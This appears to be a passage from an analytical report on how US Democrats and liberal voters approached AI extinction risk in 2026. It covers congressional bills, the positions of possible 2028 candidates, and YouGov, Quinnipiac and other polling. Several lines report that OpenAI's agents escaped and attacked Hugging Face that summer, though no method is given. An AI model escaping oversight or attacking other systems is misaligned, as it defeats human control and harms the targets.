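The bills Democrats had described to Reuters a month earlier were more familiar. They would protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centers, require independent tests of advanced AI systems, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts planned to write the testing and liability bills. Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047 and now hoped to chair the House Science Committee, wanted "responsible regulations" that also fostered innovation. Independent testing comes closest to addressing the extinction warning, but it protects people only if someone can block the release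 of a model that fails.

Even members who had called for urgent action on AI were working on data centers. Landsman was planning one large bill on the centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast, the trade site that carried the AP report. Data centers are easier to legislate on than superintelligence, and voters can see the benefit in their monthly utility bills.

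Jeffries made his most forceful AI statement of these weeks on 23 November, during a dispute over chip exports to China. He promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the Commerce Department and Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used for AI. The investigation could affect how quickly China develops advanced AI, but it would not limit what American companies may build.

Senate Democrats were debating the proposed select committee in late November, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), and lawmakers were still suggesting different versions in early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wanted a committee of both chambers modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created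 in 1946. Unlike most joint committees, the atomic energy committee could write bills itself. It also came to champion nuclear power before Congress abolished it in 1977, and an AI committee could grow close to its industry in the same way.

In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer joined Moran to start an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. Whitesides said that doing nothing and banning AI altogether were not the only options, a position somewhat different from Sanders's.

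Sanders went further on 2 December, when he declared AI a national emergency and said leading experts had warned that it could "wipe out all of humanity," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The declaration has no legal force, since only a president can declare a national emergency under federal law.

Five days later Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers, and for an end to chip sales to China, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Her call matters more for the party than another statement from Sanders because she is a former CIA analyst with a moderate reputation, although she had backed Van Hollen for leader. Warner had complained that a pause would let China move faster, and Slotkin's proposal addresses this by cutting off Chinese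 companies' access to American chips. They could still use smuggled chips or make their own, so the ban would give the United States only limited time.

Dario Amodei reasons similarly but does not call for a pause. He said he would accept a verifiable one that was "truly global" and included China, but thought this unlikely. Without one, he wanted democracies to develop AI more slowly under strong regulation and to use export controls to slow China enough to make that possible. How long they could safely go slowly depends on how far behind China is and how quickly it catches up, and experts disagree about both.

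### The possible candidates for 2028

In August, none of the possible presidential candidates Axios asked about Sanders's proposed pause had embraced it. The table compares what some of the likelier contenders have said or done. Several of these positions are older than Coxon's post. Slotkin has not announced a campaign, but *Time* calls her a rising star, and the other contenders now have her demand to respond to.

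| | Do they accept that AI could cause extinction? | Would they restrict development, or only use? | Which harm do they put first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wes Moore, governor of Maryland (November 2026) | No clear statement | Has outlined a plan for regulation; has not joined the call for a pause | People's fear of losing control |
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California (2024 to 2025) | Accepts the risk of a major catastrophe | Mostly requires disclosure; vetoed a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Mistakes in high-risk uses |
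| Mark Kelly (November 2026) | Takes the insiders' alarm seriously but does not mention extinction | Wants safeguards and examiners inside companies | None by name; compares AI with nuclear weapons |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (March 2026) | Her bill cites Hinton's estimate, but she argued from other harms | Yes, indirectly, by halting data centers | Surveillance by immigration agents |
| Ro Khanna (2024 to 2026) | Called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" | Yes, through a federal institute with power over one training method | In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face |
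| Elissa Slotkin (December 2026) | Calls AI dangerous and compares it with nuclear technology | Yes, through an immediate pause | None by name; wants limits like those on nuclear technology |

In these statements, none of the six gives their own p(doom) or says in their own words that AI could kill everyone. Ocasio-Cortez's bill comes closest, by quoting Hinton's estimate. The candidates have an obvious reason to be careful, because publicly accepting a 10% chance of extinction would make it hard to defend anything short of a halt, and calling the idea nonsense could make them look foolish after the next escape.

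By comparing AI to nuclear weapons, Kelly and Slotkin can demand strict rules without deciding whether a machine might escape human control. Nuclear weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, and almost everyone agrees that the government should control them. The comparison is weaker as a guide to policy, because the government owned the first bombs and the material for them, while private companies own the leading AI models and sell access to millions of customers.

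Moore's remark is harder to interpret. He told Axios that voters hate AI because they fear losing control, which could mean control of a superintelligence or of their own jobs and lives. The second meaning is probably closer to what most voters have in mind, and it would suit a governor who wants to talk about the economy. But people who fear extinction can still take the remark to be about their concern.

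Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna support limits on AI development without making extinction their main argument. Newsom acknowledged the risk of a catastrophe but refused to stop companies from releasing dangerous models. Whether candidates say they believe the warning is therefore a poor guide to what they would do about it.

Other Democrats have more to lose from a pause. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has promised to beat China to "AI supremacy." In August, Rahm Emanuel asked of a pause, "but then what?", and Democrats still haven't agreed on an answer. Michigan Democrats disagree among themselves. Slotkin's pause would stop new projects like the OpenAI data center whose construction jobs Governor Gretchen Whitmer celebrated in 2025.

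## What Democratic and liberal voters believe and how they rank it

Most possible Democratic candidates for 2028 avoid saying whether AI could kill everyone, but many of the voters they need worry that it could. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%.

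Liberals and Democrats overlap heavily, but many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the 61% figure for liberals does not describe the party as a whole. In early April 2026, before the year's worst incidents, 52% of Democrats were concerned.

### YouGov's repeated question

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or say they are not sure. The table combines the "very" and "somewhat" answers of all adults.

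| Dates | People interviewed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The first result comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). Before asking about extinction, YouGov asked those respondents about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in development, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity." After criticism on social media, YouGov asked about extinction again a few days later, without the lead-in and with an option to say that extinction by AI was impossible. Only 10% chose that option, and the share who were concerned did not change.

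The low point in late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) reports 37% for March 2025. So national concern fell by about ten points and then recovered. Concern among liberals probably did not rise steadily from 42% to 61% either. If it also fell in 2024, the later rise was steeper than the two endpoints suggest.

In the April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats were concerned (21% very and 31% somewhat), compared with 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents (YouGov, 2026). The parties may not have differed at all that spring, because YouGov interviewed only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, and the roughly calculated margin of error on the gap between them is nearly ten points. By September, liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart.

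These answers depend partly on whether the pollster names a specific threat, which makes it easier to picture. In another 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. AI is a technology, so the overall figure should have been at least as high as the 45% who worried about AI. Similarly, in April 2023, fewer people worried about human extinction from any cause than about extinction by AI.

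### "Concerned", "likely" and "very serious"

People's concern about extinction depends on how likely they think it is and how they feel about the outcome. A person who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, while another who thinks extinction is likely in a thousand years may not care. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 46% were concerned about AI causing extinction and 44% said it was at least somewhat likely to do so. The gap was wider for an act of God, which 62% thought was likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about.

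A question about likelihood also needs a time limit. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans in April 2023 about extinction within 10 years and within 50. A question about what AI "could" do is much easier to agree with, because even someone who puts the odds at one in a million can truthfully say yes. In a YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten humanity's existence.

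Differences in question wording account for some of the striking poll numbers that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. In a YouGov poll for the Economist on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious," compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Those risks include lost jobs and fake videos, so the result doesn't show that half of Democrats expect extinction.

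Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of all Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival, 28 points above YouGov's April figure. The summer's events may explain part of the difference, but "could potentially threaten" is also a weaker claim than "will cause the end." YouGov also let respondents choose "not sure," and 18% did. Without them, its April figure would have been about 55%.

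CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, which includes harms far less severe than extinction. Less than two weeks later, the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. Respondents could have given that answer because they worried about jobs or because they worried about extinction.

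### How Democrats rank extinction

YouGov's April 2026 survey has the most detailed comparison of Democrats' worries. Each respondent rated a random 10 of 15 possible effects of AI, then rated extinction.

| Possible result of AI | Democrats very concerned | Democrats very or somewhat concerned | Republicans very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 68% | 83% | 60% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 63% | 82% | 48% |
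| Political propaganda | 63% | 78% | 46% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 59% | 81% | 42% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 59% | 80% | 43% |
| Erosion of privacy | 58% | 79% | 53% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 54% | 72% | 34% |
| Harmful weapons | 49% | 75% | 39% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 41% | 71% | 32% |
| End of the human race | 21% | 52% | 18% |

About 240 Democrats rated each of the first nine items, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The gap between extinction and every other item is far too large for that. Nearly three times as many Democrats were very concerned about jobs as about extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

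The order is also awkward for civil-rights groups that want Congress to put discrimination first. Bias came last among Democrats out of all 15 results, so these groups can't assume that Democratic voters share their priority. The wording may partly explain the result, because "the reinforcement of societal biases" is abstract. A question about a man jailed on a false facial-recognition match might have drawn a stronger response.

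Of the 15 concerns, declining human oversight is the closest to loss of control, and it ranks near the top. It also describes a benefits office that lets software refuse claims, so the 63% probably includes people with very different fears. A politician could talk to all of them about keeping humans in charge without mentioning extinction, as many Democrats do.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Democrats' answers about weapons and extinction in the YouGov survey suggest that they also worry more about human misuse.

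Privacy and work stand out among voters in general. In an April Fox News poll, 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 56% said it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Democrats thought AI did more harm than good by double digits in all six areas the poll covered, and 61% of them had an unfavorable opinion of it.

Party is still a poor predictor of what any one person fears. In a study of 16 worries about AI, Clearer Thinking found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the demographic factors together explained only 8% of the variation between people.

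### Race, education and age

YouGov's April 2026 tables divide adults by party and, separately, by race, education and age. They do not compare Black and white Democrats, for example, so the figures here are for all adults.

In YouGov's poll, 25% of Black adults and 27% of Hispanic adults were very concerned about extinction, compared with 14% of white adults. The shares who were either very or somewhat concerned were nearly equal, at 45% of Black, 47% of Hispanic and 43% of white adults. These differences are uncertain because YouGov interviewed only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic adults. People without a college degree were also more likely than graduates to be very concerned, by 20% to 14%, but only three points more likely to be very or somewhat concerned.

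More surprisingly, the age gap in concern about AI ending humanity has closed. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people 65 and older. Three years later, the share had fallen to 43% among adults under 30 and risen to 44% among those 65 and older. For Democratic strategists, this means extinction is no longer mainly a young person's issue.

### Believing the warning and voting on something else

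The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 about their belief in AI extinction and about the salience of AI, meaning how much the issue counts when they rank priorities or choose a candidate. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of all respondents thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Respondents who thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue made up 25% of the sample.

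Of every 100 Democratic and liberal voters, 27 think extinction by AI is likely, but only about two of those 27 rank AI among their top two issues. Another four voters rank AI that high but don't think extinction is likely. They are presumably concerned about other AI issues, such as jobs or data centers.

Voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone were at most slightly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. About 7% of them made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding in the published percentages could account for the whole difference.

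The public results do not include separate figures for Democrats, who were 35% of the likely voters in another poll that month. If The Argument's sample had a similar share of Democrats, at most about 17% of them named AI, even assuming that every voter who named it was a Democrat. The true share was almost certainly lower.

Voters can care about AI without ranking it as a top issue. A voter who puts it third, behind rent and health care, counts as not ranking it. Some of the 25% may have been thinking of the distant future, and others may doubt that any candidate could help. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would do in 2022 until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. OpenAI's escaped agents injured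 nobody, however, whereas that ruling immediately changed what women in many states could legally do.

The nearest later evidence is NBC's November 2026 exit poll, which asked a different question from The Argument's. NBC combined AI with data centers, named the subject for respondents, and polled people who had already voted. AI may well have become more salient after June, but the two results can't show by how much.

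### What Democrats want done

Voters who don't rank AI highly can still have clear preferences about it. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by AIPI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Respondents heard no opposing argument, so their agreement is weak evidence that they hold this view firmly.

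The group also asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems, to last until research had proved such systems safe. This resembles the pause that Sanders and Casar proposed three months later. Among Democrats, 73% chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation of AI systems, but only 26% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures for advanced models, which 64% preferred.

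Many Democrats therefore seem willing to accept a ban if they think nothing else is available, which helps explain how supporters and opponents of a pause can both say the public agrees with them. The preference for something milder than a ban may have lasted through the summer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of all Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

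### Why liberals became more worried

Greater familiarity with AI is the easiest explanation to test, but it fits the polling poorly. People who know AI better tend to worry more. In April 2023, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. But if familiarity caused the worry, concern should have risen as chatbots spread, and it fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Conservatives also had three years to become familiar with AI, yet they were no more concerned at the end than at the start.

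The timing of the 2026 incidents is consistent with the last part of the rise. Concern among Democrats was at 52% in early April, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon gave his warning. If liberals' views were similar then, their concern rose by about nine points over the summer. This is only a guess, because liberals may already have been more worried than other Democrats.

The incidents cannot explain why national concern rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and they don't explain why conservatives, who had access to the same news, were no more worried than in 2023. A general turn against AI over the summer doesn't explain these results either. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Other surveys found opinion worsening before the July attack. Pew Research Center's *Young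 adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey, reports growing worry about AI in daily life and about jobs, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement.

The timing also limits how much of voters' concern Sanders could have caused. In 2025 he talked about AI mainly as a threat to work, and he did not warn the Senate about an existential threat until February 2026. National concern was 43% in June 2025 and 45% in April 2026, just after he announced his data-center bill. He could still have influenced liberals. If they are about a quarter of adults, a ten-point rise among them would lift the national figure by only two or three points, which a poll of 1,100 people could easily miss. Few other Democratic leaders had said whether they believed the warning, so they gave their voters less guidance.

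Distrust of technology executives allied with Trump is the best explanation for why liberals' views shifted and conservatives' did not. National concern began to recover within months of Trump's return to office. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, the widest gap between the parties was over the concentration of power in technology companies. Sixty percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were very concerned about it, compared with 40% of Trump voters.

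In AIPI's June poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer required safety reviews to voluntary ones (70% to 62%), but less likely to support the testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies (56% to 65%). One plausible reason is that Democrats wanted strict rules but did not trust Trump's officials to apply them.

This explanation has two problems. Democrats' worry about AI in daily life was growing before Trump returned. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* describes a longer shift in which Democrats became more worried and Republicans less. Distrust also extends beyond the left, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. No poll cited here shows that the liberals who distrust executives are the ones who started to fear extinction.

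The timing therefore suggests that the rise began in the first half of 2025, and the events of summer 2026 may have added to it. Sanders and anger at Trump's allies in the industry may also have contributed, but this is conjecture. A pollster could test both by showing people the same warning and attributing it at random to Sanders, an AI executive, an independent scientist or nobody.

### Which party voters trust on AI

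In the April Fox News poll, 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Independents preferred Democrats by 54% to 46%, and 13% of Republicans also chose Democrats.

Respondents to AP-NORC's September poll could choose neither party, and 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. Some opinions may have changed since April, but the extra option probably explains more of the difference from the Fox poll, in which nearly everyone chose a party. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, but Democrats had gained no clear advantage from that dissatisfaction.
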